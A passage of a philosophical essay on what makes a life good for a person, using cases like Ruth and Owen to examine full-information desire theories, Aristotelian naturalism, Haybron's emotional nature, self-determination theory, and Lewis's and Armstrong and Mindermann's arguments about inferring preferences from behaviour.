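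Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is amnesia. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But running the shop might feel very different from remembering it among the memories of a hundred other careers, so the advisor might still misjudge it. The procedure might also drive him mad. We could stipulate that he stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to Owen to speak for him would.

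Sobel's last objection is that an advisor who has known such heights might look at the real Owen as we might look at ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide he would be better off dead. That advice isn't necessarily wrong, because sometimes a person is better off dead. But it may come from the contrast between the two lives, even if the shopkeeper's life is perfectly good. A defender can answer that a fully informed advisor knows about contrast effects and can allow for them. However, people who know that a contrast is distorting their judgement often can't undo the distortion. If we require the advisor to undo it, we are telling him how to value a life as well as giving him information.

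The best reply to the first three objections is to replace the single advisor with a parliament. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, crazy88 and a co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and appointing some of them to vote and make deals. Nobody needs amnesia, and members who disagree can still reach a decision. The two writers admit that the worry about being better off dead remains. They also see new problems, the first being that no member has lived all the lives under discussion. If most of the paths lead to madness, a parliament chosen at random will be mad too. Accurate simulations might also be beings to whom we owe something.

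There is also the matter of how to count the votes. Suppose nine informed Owens are deciding how the real one should spend the next ten years:

- Four prefer the cello to teaching, and teaching to the shop.
- Three prefer the shop to teaching, and teaching to the cello.
- Two prefer teaching to the shop, and the shop to the cello.

If the option with the most first choices wins, Owen should go back to the cello. If the option with the fewest first choices is dropped before a second vote, teaching is eliminated and the shop beats the cello by five to four. If the winner has to beat each rival head to head, teaching wins, beating the cello by five to four and the shop by six to three. All three rules are reasonable, and a complete account of motivation could predict every ballot without giving any reason to prefer one of them. Deals between the members wouldn't solve this, because the deal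 each would accept depends on what happens if there is no deal.

If any of the three results would suit Owen well enough, the parliament could still be a useful guide. But it can't define what is best for him until someone justifies a way of counting.

### Would the advisor have any authority?

Even if the advisor knows everything, Owen or Ruth might have no reason to listen. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains her objection with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her advisor needs empathy that the woman herself may lack. If the advisor then wants her to be kinder, she may not care. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Murphy (1999) compares this objection to a familiar complaint about Rawls's theory of justice,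 that agreements between imaginary people don't bind real ones.

Rosati assumes that nothing can be good for a person unless it connects with what she cares about. Sarch (2010) argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for such a requirement succeeds. If he is right, her objection loses its main support. But full-information theorists can't fully welcome this, because the connection with a person's own concerns was a large part of the reason to look for her good in her desires.

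Rosati herself suggests a better reply. According to Shemmer, she allows that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided the advisor's standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want a bird's-eye view. That condition fits Ruth, who on a bad Sunday evening does want to know what she would think if she had tried both lives, but not the chocolate-hater, who never wanted a chocolate-lover's opinion.

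Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, and so deal poorly with the question of what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Ruth wishes she were warmer, the advisor can take that wish into account. This seems right, but it leaves open how much weight an ideal should have against everything else she wants.

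Conversely, Shemmer asks why the advisor should care about the person being advised. John would like his neighbour to clean their common path more often, but this wish reflects John's goals and isn't evidence about the neighbour's good. If an informed Owen wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the shopkeeper, we would suspect him of spite. We could require the advisor to be benevolent, but being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, so the definition would rely on the notion it was supposed to explain.

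Shemmer also imagines an advisor who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who wants his actual self to convert too. To rule this out, Shemmer limits the advisor to advice that someone the actual person reasonably trusts could see is justified. He thinks this makes Railton's account coherent, but that it no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

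Rosati's other main objection is that a fully informed advisor could not exist. As Norlin explains it, choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing whether to become more attentive to other people's feelings or stay firmly oblivious to them means choosing which sensibilities to have. An advisor who could fully appreciate both kinds of life would have to be so changeable that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference for either. Murphy quotes a related point from Sobel, that the limitations these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

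Loeb also doubts that anyone could have the whole forecast, and adds that learning enough would take lifetimes. He argues against lowering the standard to what a person could learn from the science of her time, because her good would then implausibly depend on when she lived.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the ideal advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests requiring the advisor to know less, perhaps only what the person is capable of knowing. Ruth's advisor would then have a recognisably human mind, and people often compare lives sensibly without knowing everything about them. But what a person is capable of knowing depends on how much time and help she has. If one more month of study would reverse the advice, the theory must explain why the advisor should lack what that month would teach, which is a smaller version of Loeb's problem about dates.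 In a later reply to a critic, Rosati concluded that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject desire theories of welfare altogether, citing her 1995 paper as part of the case.

### The same facts in two orders

Suppose all these problems can be solved, and an advisor can know everything. Joe Carlsmith points out in *On the limits of idealized values* that what the advisor ends up valuing might still depend on the order in which they learn things. Two versions of Ruth can show how.

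Each of them learns, as vividly as anyone could, what it would have been like to keep her friends, including the dinners, the jokes and the phone calls in bad weeks. Each also learns what her research will lead to, including the recovery of a fishery. We can score Ruth's preference, with positive numbers meaning she prefers a life with more friends and negative numbers meaning she prefers the life she has. She starts at zero, and either discovery would move her four points from there. But people's existing concerns affect how they take in new facts, so suppose that a discovery that goes against her current leaning moves her only half as far.

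The Ruth who learns about friendship first goes to +4, then falls to +2 when she learns about her research. She is glad about the fishery but thinks she gave up too much for it. The Ruth who learns about the research first goes to −4, then rises to −2 when she learns about friendship. She would have enjoyed the dinners but doesn't regret missing them. Both know the same facts, yet they prefer opposite lives. Going over the facts repeatedly, as Brandt recommended, widens the gap. After a second round the scores are +4 and −4, whichever order each of them uses for that round.

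On this theory, Ruth's informed response is what makes one life better for her, so there is no prior fact about how far the dinners *ought* to move her. Without such a fact, a defender has no clear basis for dismissing the halving as a bias that an ideal advisor would not have. In geography, by contrast, we could check whether the halving led to false beliefs. The halving may also be part of caring about anything, since someone who has come to love one city is less easily won over by the next.

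A complete account of motivation would explain the halving and predict both scores. It could also tell us how often real people would end up wanting different things after learning the same facts in different orders, which nobody now knows. If they nearly always ended up wanting the same things, this objection would be much weaker. Where they didn't, the account would give no reason to prefer one order. We could average Ruth's two scores and get zero, but somebody would have to decide that averaging was right.

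Perhaps in such cases neither life is better for her than the other. Carlsmith is sympathetic to tolerating some indeterminacy of this kind, since some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs makes someone bald. He adds that different idealised versions of a person may still agree on a great deal. Hardly any of his own, for example, would want to spend their lives eating bricks. A full-information account can therefore rule out many bad lives without ranking all the good ones. But in a case like Ruth's the versions disagree, and Leila and Martin could each appeal to the version who agrees with them.

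### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) questions whether someone who bases a person's good on her desires can justify using the desires she would have if fully informed instead of the ones she actually has. If I want to know the time from my watch, it makes sense to check that the battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the time were whatever my watch read, a slow watch couldn't be wrong, and charging the battery wouldn't help me get the right time. Enoch thinks desire theorists are in the second position. They say that a person's informed desires make things good for her, but the natural reason to inform desires is to make them track what is already good.

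Full-information theorists could instead define a person's good by their actual desires, but then bleach would be good for a man who wants it. They could also say that they idealise desires because doing so gives better answers. Enoch considers this ad hoc, since many possible theories give the same answers and a theory needs further support. He grants that his argument is weaker against theorists who openly want to revise the ordinary notion of value, and Sobel notes that several leading full-information theorists do.

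Sobel also gives his own reason for requiring full information, using Sidgwick's phrase "perfect forecast". If someone wants a thing because she is wrong about what it would be like, she wants it only as she falsely imagines it. Information makes her desire respond to the real thing. A careful test of which ice cream a person likes best would have her cleanse her palate between flavours and taste them in varying order. The test's designers can choose these conditions without any view about which flavour she ought to like. Sobel adds that anyone rigging a theory to get answers they already believed would be unlikely to choose a fully informed person as the judge, because it is so hard to know what such a person would want.

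I think this succeeds against the claim that desire theorists have *no* reason to inform desires. It explains why the bleach-drinker's wish counts for little without assuming that water is good for him. But both Ruths had a perfect forecast, so Sobel's reason doesn't help to choose between them. It also supports calmness, empathy or becoming more like the person one wishes to be only if accurate understanding requires them. Enoch was not satisfied either, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey argues that both sides overlook the different roles idealisation can play. In his view, a theory based on people's attitudes does need to idealise those attitudes, but not in the way most such theories do.

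### Who chooses the idealisation?

Carlsmith had long taken something like the informed-self view as his best guess about value in general, not just about well-being. His first worry is that people don't have a list of ultimate values stored in their heads. If they did, an advisor could hold the list fixed and add knowledge. But beliefs, feelings and habits of thought are tangled together, and the idealisation has to turn them into coherent values. Some ways of doing this look more like brainwashing than insight. Suppose a novel with no false statements regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this change a corruption before reading the novel but a discovery afterwards, so it is unclear whether her informed self should have read it.

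A person could choose the procedure for idealising herself that she now prefers. But people have conflicting preferences about procedures too, and it isn't obvious why those preferences should overrule all the others. They can also be mistaken. Someone might like a method of reflection until she learns that it would lead her to abandon her children. Alternatively, she could choose the procedure that her idealised self would prefer, but this is circular, because we need a procedure to determine who her idealised self is. Requiring the idealised self to approve of the procedure that produced it doesn't help, because a skilfully brainwashed person would probably approve of the brainwashing.

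One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested going in small steps, with each improved self approving the next. This may be sensible in practice, since a rested and better informed Ruth is probably a better judge of what to read next than a tired one. But the reader offered it as a useful guide, not a definition, and agreed that even simple steps involve value judgements.

Full information could also make the advisor very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate mirror-like machines that are probably not conscious. The advisor can't explain why, but insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. A complete account of motivation might confirm that Carlsmith would come to think this after a particular series of improvements, but he would still have to decide whether he had discovered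 something precious or been led astray.

Carlsmith's final worry is about passivity. Suppose Ruth believes she should do whatever she would do if fully informed, and one day she becomes fully informed. What she should do now depends on what she would do, but that depends on what she thinks she should do, so her belief can't help her decide. At some point she has to choose without an advisor to copy. Carlsmith concludes that a person's values are partly something she makes, and that she may reject even an idealised self that every idealisation procedure converges on. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend doesn't have to obey that self.

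A defender of Railton could accept this but reply that the friend was worried about what to value, while Railton's account covers only what is good for a person. People can turn down what is good for them, for someone else's sake or out of stubbornness. So if Ruth's advisor tells her to see more of her friends and she goes back to the lab, she may just be declining a benefit. But she may instead think the advisor is wrong about what would benefit her. In that case, they disagree about what is good for her, which the advisor's verdict was supposed to define.

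## Can human nature supply the standard of flourishing?

A vet can tell that a dog isn't thriving because she knows how healthy dogs live. She doesn't need to know what the dog would want if it were fully informed. Many followers of Aristotle think we can judge human lives in a similar way, because a good human life is one that fulfils human nature. On their view, Ruth may be missing something even if every informed version of her prefers the laboratory. A complete account of motivation would describe much of human nature, so it might also describe the standard for a good life.

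### From wolves to people

Philippa Foot gave this view its best-known modern form in *Natural Goodness* (2001), which builds on her former student Michael Thompson's work on how people describe living things. Interviewed by Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, Foot introduced the idea with the sentence "Humans have 32 teeth". Very few adults have all 32, so the sentence can't mean that all humans do, or even most. Thompson calls such sentences natural-history judgements. They describe how a kind of creature lives, and a creature that lives differently doesn't make them false. "Wolves hunt in packs" is another. Foot's argument about wolves runs roughly like this:

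1. Wolves feed, defend themselves, grow and raise young.
2. They get their food by hunting in packs.
3. So a wolf that is as it should be takes part in the hunt.
4. This wolf eats from the kill but never joins the hunt.
5. So this wolf is defective, as it would be if it had bad eyesight.

The third step seems to derive a value from a description, which Hume thought logic alone could not do. Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, replies that the description already relied on a standard. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but only part of growth in a human being, so nobody can tell which process they are seeing without some idea of how that kind of creature lives. Describing a wolf as hunting or feeding likewise requires an idea of how wolves live, and that same idea lets us judge that a wolf hunts or feeds badly.

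Foot does not count every unusual feature as a defect. A peacock needs a colourful tail to get a mate, so a dull tail is a defect, but as far as she knew, the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for the bird, so a blue tit without one is merely unusual. The standard also doesn't always change with the animal's surroundings. A wolf in a zoo might be better off without fierceness, but the lack of it is still a defect in a wolf.

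Foot thinks the same reasoning applies to people, who have different needs. Humans need temperance because they can learn what alcohol does to them and hold back, whereas animals that liked it and had plenty of it would probably drink themselves to death. Humans also need to be able to rely on one another's promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that reason nevertheless brings what she calls a "sea change". People act on their own view of what is good, so the main thing to evaluate is how they reason and choose. Foot says that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have them need not be.

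Rosalind Hursthouse gives a fuller list in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She says we evaluate social animals by how well their features and behaviour serve four ends: the individual's survival, the continuation of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. She uses the same ends to test whether a human character trait is a virtue. She adds that humans characteristically pursue these ends in a rational way, meaning a way they can rightly see they have reason to follow. Ruth does badly on enjoyment but fairly well on the functioning of the group, since her research will help a fishery to recover. Hursthouse offers no formula for weighing the ends against each other, and Leila and Martin disagree about what Ruth can *rightly* see reason to do.

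As with Owen, being a good specimen is not the same as doing well. The wolf that stays behind gets its meat without being kicked by an elk, so it doesn't seem to be worse off. Foot tried to connect the two in humans through the case of Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children. She said that someone who made it possible for them to go on getting their pleasures would not have benefited them, and concluded that a person's good excludes the pursuit of evil. A hedonist can reply that we hesitate to call this help a benefit because the helper would have done something dreadful. The example also doesn't show which of two innocent lives is better, such as Ruth's with more friends or Ruth's with more research.

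Thomas Hurka does not claim to close the gap. In *Perfectionism* (1993), he defines human nature as the properties that are essential to humans and that they have only because they are living things. The second condition excludes trivial properties such as being identical to oneself, which everything has. He argues that the remaining properties are a working body and two kinds of rationality, one for forming beliefs and one for acting on intentions. Each can be more or less developed. Knowledge that explains a great deal is better than knowledge of scattered facts, and a plan that organises years of activity is better than a series of whims. Ruth's life is excellent by these measures, but Hurka can rank it highly without saying that it is good *for her*. As Haybron (2008) notes in *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing*, Hurka rejects the interpretation of his view as a theory of well-being.

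### Evolution and the idea of a human essence

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued that evolved species have no essences. Mutation and selection keep changing the mix of traits in a population, so there may be no trait that all humans have and nothing else has. If there is one now, that is a temporary fact about the population. On Hull's view, organisms belong to a species because of their ancestry, much as people belong to a family. If a family has had red hair for six generations, a dark-haired baby still belongs to it, and nothing is wrong with the baby.

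This is a serious problem for Hurka, who needs properties that every human must have. Some people never develop the ability to reason but are still human. The problem is less serious for Thompson, because his judgements about what is characteristic of a species don't imply that every member has the trait. He points out that some cats are born blind, although sight is characteristic of cats.

But species also change. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, considers the ancestors of the emu. Unusually small wings are a defect if we think of these birds as a flying species, but a sensible saving of resources if we think of them as flightless. Woodcock accepts that Foot's defenders can deal with such cases by revising the description of the species. But he says they can do this only because people partly determine the standard themselves,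 rather than discovering it entirely by observing the birds.

Variation within a species raises a similar problem. Suppose wolves that skip the hunt do better than the others when they are rare, because they avoid injury, but worse when they are common, because the pack then catches too little. Natural selection could keep them at, say, a tenth of the population indefinitely. A biologist could say that wolves have two ways of getting food, and would have no reason to call either a defect. John Hare makes the related point, according to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command*, that because a trait is adaptive only in some conditions, there is no definite answer about how common it ought to be in a species. Woodcock credits Alasdair MacIntyre with noticing that a lasting minority of humans might likewise survive by breaking promises.

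Foot's defenders reply that biologists could not recognise an organism without some idea of its form of life, so biology cannot show that there are no such forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an open dispute, with critics such as Tim Lewens treating life forms as useful rules of thumb. Even if the defenders are right, they will have shown only that we cannot do without some description of how humans live. Martin would write that humans live among friends, and Leila that they give themselves to demanding work. Both could cite many healthy people as examples.

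### The wolf that can ask why

John McDowell raised a different objection in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995). He imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It feels the usual impulse to join the hunt, but it can now ask whether to act on it. If we tell the wolf that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree but point out that nothing follows about what *it* needs to do, just as we can't infer how many teeth a particular person has from the fact that humans have 32. Natural-history judgements like these remain true despite exceptions, so the wolf can accept the one about wolves while proposing to be an exception to it.

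Foot replies that someone who asks why he should act well is asking for a reason to be rational, and that reasons have to stop somewhere. To show that being rational involves more than getting what one wants, she asked Voorhoeve about a young smoker who doesn't care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve was reluctant to call him irrational if he was consistent, but admitted he was torn. Foot thought the smoker was plainly being silly. If he is failing to respond to a reason even though he doesn't care about his future health, it is hard to explain why someone who doesn't care about justice isn't failing in the same way.

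The comparison gives some support to the idea that Ruth could have a reason to see her friends whether or not she wants to. But most people already agree that lung cancer is bad for the smoker, while there is no such agreement that a life like Ruth's is bad for her.

Thompson thinks McDowell has misread Foot as trying to justify ethics from outside. On Thompson's interpretation, different rational species could have different standards of good reasoning. One species might reason only about how to get what it already wants, while another might also care about its own future but never about justice. Humans treat a promise as a reason to do what they promised. Thompson says we properly know that this is sound reasoning from the inside, as creatures who reason that way, rather than "from a close study of human life". He adds that it is sound partly because humans in general reason that way.

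That answers McDowell's example of the wolf, at least if the wolf's reasoning has changed along with its powers. On Thompson's view, the complete account of motivation would contain the very facts that make justice a reason for humans, yet, oddly, people would not learn from it that justice is a reason. The account would also record other habits of thought that are just as widespread, such as treating an insult as a reason for revenge. If being widespread helps make the thought about promises sound, Thompson needs to explain why it doesn't do the same for the thought about insults.

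### Natural traits that nobody admires

Revenge is one of several traits that are awkward for the view that human nature sets the standard of flourishing. People have been aggressive, suspicious of strangers and jealous of their neighbours throughout recorded history. Bernard Williams remarked that a philosopher looking for what distinguishes humans from other animals might choose killing things for fun. Elijah Millgram calls the tendency to overlook such facts the "Pollyanna Problem", after the always cheerful heroine of a children's novel.

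Hurka can say that aggression isn't essential to being human, since a perfectly gentle person would still be human. But a person with no friends would still be human too, so the same test excludes friendship from human nature. Hurka can then include friendship only as a way of exercising reason, which seems a strange explanation of why going out to dinner would be good for Ruth.

Foot has a better reply, which appeals to what people need. They can't raise children, trade or grow old safely among people who attack each other at will, so a readiness to attack is a defect. This argument works well against violence between neighbours but less well against raids on outsiders, which have fed many communities and held them together. Foot would say that human good is not the same as survival and reproduction, so a raid that promotes both may still be bad. But then she is relying on a view about which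 natural ways of living are good to choose between them.

Her defenders could try to rely less on observation, but Woodcock quotes Richard Kim's warning that theorists who stop checking their picture of humans against real people invite wishful thinking. Theorists who do rely on observation risk mistaking the customs of their own time for human nature. According to Harvey (2016), in *Nature, Feminism, and Flourishing*, this is one reason feminist philosophers are wary of appeals to human nature, even though several of them criticise oppression for preventing people from flourishing. Harvey thinks these critics need some account of human nature that includes values, but leaves open how anyone could justify it objectively.

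### Haybron's emotional nature

Perhaps the relevant nature is the individual's own. Daniel Haybron holds that well-being consists in self-fulfillment, which consists partly in authentic happiness, or happiness that reflects who one really is. By happiness he means a person's overall emotional condition, including moods and not just passing pleasures. A moment's irritation at a fly barely affects this condition. Losing oneself in sailing a boat can count towards happiness, even though the sailor may not notice any feeling at the time. Haybron stresses that "happy" in this sense is a purely psychological term. He argues separately that happiness is good for people, by connecting it with the self.

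Each person has an emotional nature, a characteristic set of dispositions to be happy in some circumstances and unhappy in others. A complete account of motivation could establish whether Ruth's loneliness is a brief ache on Sunday evenings or affects her whole week, and predict how she would feel after a year of regular dinners with friends. Unhappiness also changes how people react to things, and a depressed person who hates every party isn't necessarily unsociable, so the account would have to separate Ruth's usual dispositions from the effects of her present mood.

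Suppose the result is that Ruth has a sociable emotional nature and is unhappy because her life doesn't suit it, but she still thinks the research matters more. On a full-information account, she might be living the life that is best for her. Haybron denies that a person's values, meaning her general sense of what matters, settle which life is best for her. In his examples of Henry and Claudia, he stipulates that no amount of reflection would change their preferences. He thinks such cases are unlikely in real life, but the stipulation makes clear that how well they are doing does not depend wholly on what they think, or would think after reflection. Because people's emotional natures don't always follow their values, someone can know all the facts, reason well, and still approve of a life that goes against a deep part of who she is.

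Haybron's view avoids several of the earlier problems. It doesn't require a trait that all humans share, so Hull's argument doesn't affect it. It also explains why the complete file might favour Martin over Leila. The view allows that cruelty could suit a cruel person's nature. Foot would reject this, though we might accept that bad people sometimes do well.

Ruth could reasonably reply that marine biology is who she is, and that her low spirits are part of being herself. Haybron agrees that there is more to the self than emotion, but then someone has to decide whether her moods or her commitments count for more. Emotional natures can also change. Haybron allows that values, character and habits of thought help to form them, and that someone who learns to explain events more optimistically may change herself by doing so. Suppose Ruth could either call her friends or teach herself not to mind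 being alone. Calling her friends would suit the nature she has now, but solitude would suit her better after the training. Haybron needs a further reason to give priority to her present nature.

### Are there universal psychological needs?

People may have some requirements in common, however much their emotional natures differ. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory is the most developed attempt by psychologists to identify them. In their theory, people need autonomy, the sense of acting willingly and in line with what one endorses; competence, the sense of being effective; and relatedness, the sense of being close to others and mattering to them. A person can be autonomous in this sense without being independent, as a nun is when she wholeheartedly accepts a rule of obedience. A teenager who rebels because his friends expect it may not be autonomous.

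In 2000, Deci and Ryan defined needs as innate psychological nutriments that are essential for ongoing psychological growth, integrity and well-being. A need therefore differs from a desire. People can want fame and gain nothing from it, or suffer from a lack of company they don't want. Sailors with scurvy likewise needed vitamin C before anyone had heard of it.

Researchers have tested the theory in several countries:

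- Kennon Sheldon and colleagues (2001) asked students in the United States and South Korea to describe their most satisfying recent experiences and rate how far each of ten candidate needs had been met. Autonomy, competence and relatedness were consistently among the top four, along with self-esteem. Money and luxury, and popularity and influence, mattered less.
- Valery Chirkov and colleagues (2003) asked people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices, some individualist and some collectivist. In all four countries, people who followed them more willingly tended to report higher well-being.
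- Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Satisfaction of each need was separately associated with feeling alive and being satisfied with life. The associations did not depend on how strongly people said they wanted the need satisfied.

The last result matters most for Ruth, because it suggests that a person who cares little about company still needs it. The second is good evidence against the common suspicion that autonomy matters only to Westerners. But the studies covered only a handful of countries, and two relied mainly on students. Fowers (2021), in *Is There a "There" There?*, criticises several other psychological models of flourishing because researchers at American universities devised them, wrote questionnaires to match and then translated the questionnaires for use abroad. Anthropologists have found cultures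 in which harmony with the surrounding land, or with tradition, seems far more important to a good life than anything about the individual. A questionnaire about three needs can show that those three matter in Peru, but it can't reveal a fourth that nobody thought to ask about. Sheldon's team reduced this risk by testing ten needs, but they chose those ten themselves and could still have missed others.

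The definition of a need also contains an evaluative premise. Needs are always relative to some end, as a burglar needs a crowbar to force a door and a tomato plant needs light to grow. Self-determination theorists say that people need relatedness for growth, integrity and well-being, and they often measure well-being by vitality, life satisfaction and the absence of depression. Experiments and surveys can show that relatedness contributes to these. But it follows that relatedness contributes to flourishing only if we assume that a life with more vitality, more satisfaction and less depression is, to that extent, better for the person living it.

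Nearly everyone accepts that assumption when the alternative is misery. But suppose Ruth's isolation only makes her somewhat less lively and less satisfied than she could be, while the hours she saves go into work she does superbly. Her needs for competence and autonomy are met. Self-determination theory predicts that she would feel better if she saw more of her friends. Leila can accept this, but she still thinks the improvement in Ruth's research is worth more to Ruth than feeling better would be.

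## Could a complete description of a brain show what a person values?

Ruth's brain contains cells, chemicals and electrical signals, none of which is labelled "wants company". Her complete file has so far listed her desires as if they could be read directly from her brain, but someone would have to infer them from these physical facts. Nearly every theory of well-being depends on knowing what she wants.

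### Lewis's principles for reading a mind

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl but nothing about his mind. We know the mass and charge of each particle in him, his physical history and how he would respond to other circumstances. The problem is to work out from the physical facts alone what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

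Lewis was not suggesting a way to investigate real people. He wanted to know how physical facts settle the facts about a mind, and the all-knowing investigator just makes the question vivid. He assumed that two people who are physically exactly alike can't differ in what they believe or want. That doesn't tell the investigator how to get from one kind of fact to the other, so Lewis added six principles, which he took from the common-sense understanding of people:

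1. *Charity*: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, allowing for the life he has had.
2. *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
3. *Truthfulness*: Karl and the people he talks to try to say things only when they are true, and expect the same of each other.
4. *Generativity*: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of Karl's sentences.
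5. *Manifestation*: what Karl is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
6. *Triangle*: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Charity and Rationalization are normative, because applying them requires a view about what is worth believing or wanting and what counts as a good reason. The other four mostly concern language. We would find it hard to do without the normative ones. The man who drinks from the glass of bleach may want water and think he has found some, or he may want bleach and know exactly what he is drinking. His arm moves the same way in both cases. If he spits the bleach out, he may have discovered his mistake or changed his mind. We say he wanted water partly because people have good reason to want water and hardly any to want bleach.

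Lewis expected the objection that this "ought" is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" He also rejected a crude form of Charity that would credit Karl with all our tastes, since Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel, for example. In the form Lewis preferred, Karl and his interpreters share roughly the same basic values, and most of their differences come from their different beliefs.

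If Leila and Martin each interpret Ruth's brain charitably, Leila may lean towards finding a basic desire to do excellent work, and Martin a basic desire for friends. A desire theorist who asked either of them for a list of Ruth's desires would then get one that already reflected a view about what is worth wanting. Lewis would say that Charity draws on platitudes everyone shares, not on personal enthusiasms, and that Ruth's behaviour limits what anyone can plausibly say about her. That should make the two lists similar, though perhaps not similar enough to settle what is best for her.

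### Three explanations of a slice of cake

Without any normative principles, the interpreter is much worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result about this for researchers who want AI systems to infer what people value by watching what they do. Three terms are needed:

- A *policy*, π, says what a person would do in every possible situation.
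- A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it.
- A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R fit a person's behavior π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those values and that way of planning would do exactly what the person does.

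Suppose Martin eats in a canteen that offers cake or salad, and he always takes the cake. At least three pairs fit him:

| Reading of Martin | Score for cake | Score for salad | Planner | Best lunch for him, by these scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest score | Cake |
| Anti-rational salad-lover | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest score | Salad |
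| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the scores are | Neither is better |

Watching Martin eat more lunches won't show which of the three readings is right, because they all predict that he'll choose cake every time. Offering him stale cake won't help either. A policy covers every situation, so if he would refuse stale cake, each reading can include that refusal. Any reward function fits Martin's behavior if we pair it with a planner that does whatever he does regardless of the scores.

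In physics, it does no harm if two theories always make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival that no data could distinguish from it, and observes that either would work for prediction. But an AI that served Martin's lunch would need to know which reading was right. If it guessed wrong, he could lose as much as 2 points, since cake might score −1 and salad 1, or the reverse. Tossing a coin would reduce the largest expected loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general proof that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

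Small children provide a real example of anti-rational behaviour. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that she will get the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and end up with two. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

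Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, which might seem to favour the cake-lover. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. They argue that simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible reading:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit Martin can work out his policy by running the planner on the rewards. This takes only a short program, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
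2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the three readings with a few more lines of code. For the cake-lover, give a score of 1 to whatever the policy chooses and 0 to everything else. For the salad-lover, reverse the signs of the scores and make the planner aim for the lowest. For the creature of habit, use the policy as the planner and set every score to zero.
3. So all three readings are about as simple as any reading can be.
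4. A sensible account of Martin would also say when he makes mistakes and how large they are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the sensible account is probably more complicated.

Interpreting Martin as a rational cake-lover isn't sensible either, because it implies that he never makes a mistake. If he leaves his umbrella on a train, he must have wanted to leave it there.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth step as a conjecture, but they give good evidence for it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of Martin would need many such details. Even if we had them all, we could reverse the sign of every score and the aim of the planner to get an opposite account that was almost as simple. The behaviour would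 stay the same because the two minus signs cancel.

A critic of the argument pointed out that goals make behaviour easier to describe. When hockey teams change ends for the second period, someone who knows what each team is trying to do has to update only one fact, while someone who has only a list of the players' movements has to rewrite it. This gives us a reason to look for goals. But if we described the players as trying to avoid scoring and always doing the opposite of what they intend, we would also have to change only one fact when the teams switched ends.

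Armstrong and Mindermann's result is better seen as a case of underdetermination, in which all the evidence fits several incompatible interpretations. They call it an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", which is a little misleading because the claim that Martin wants cake is about what he is like, not what he ought to eat. Hume's gap comes later, when we ask whether getting what he wants would be good for him.

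The result also gives us no reason to suspect that Martin secretly hates cake. Lewis would say that a desire for salad that never moved a person towards salad, even when nothing stood in the way, wouldn't be a desire for salad. His Rationalization principle therefore rules out the anti-rational reading. People who are partly irrational are harder to interpret. Suppose Martin takes the cake every day but says every evening that he wishes he'd had the salad. Rationalization suggests that he prefers cake. His words suggest that he prefers salad and is weak-willed, and Charity may support that reading if we think health is worth caring about.

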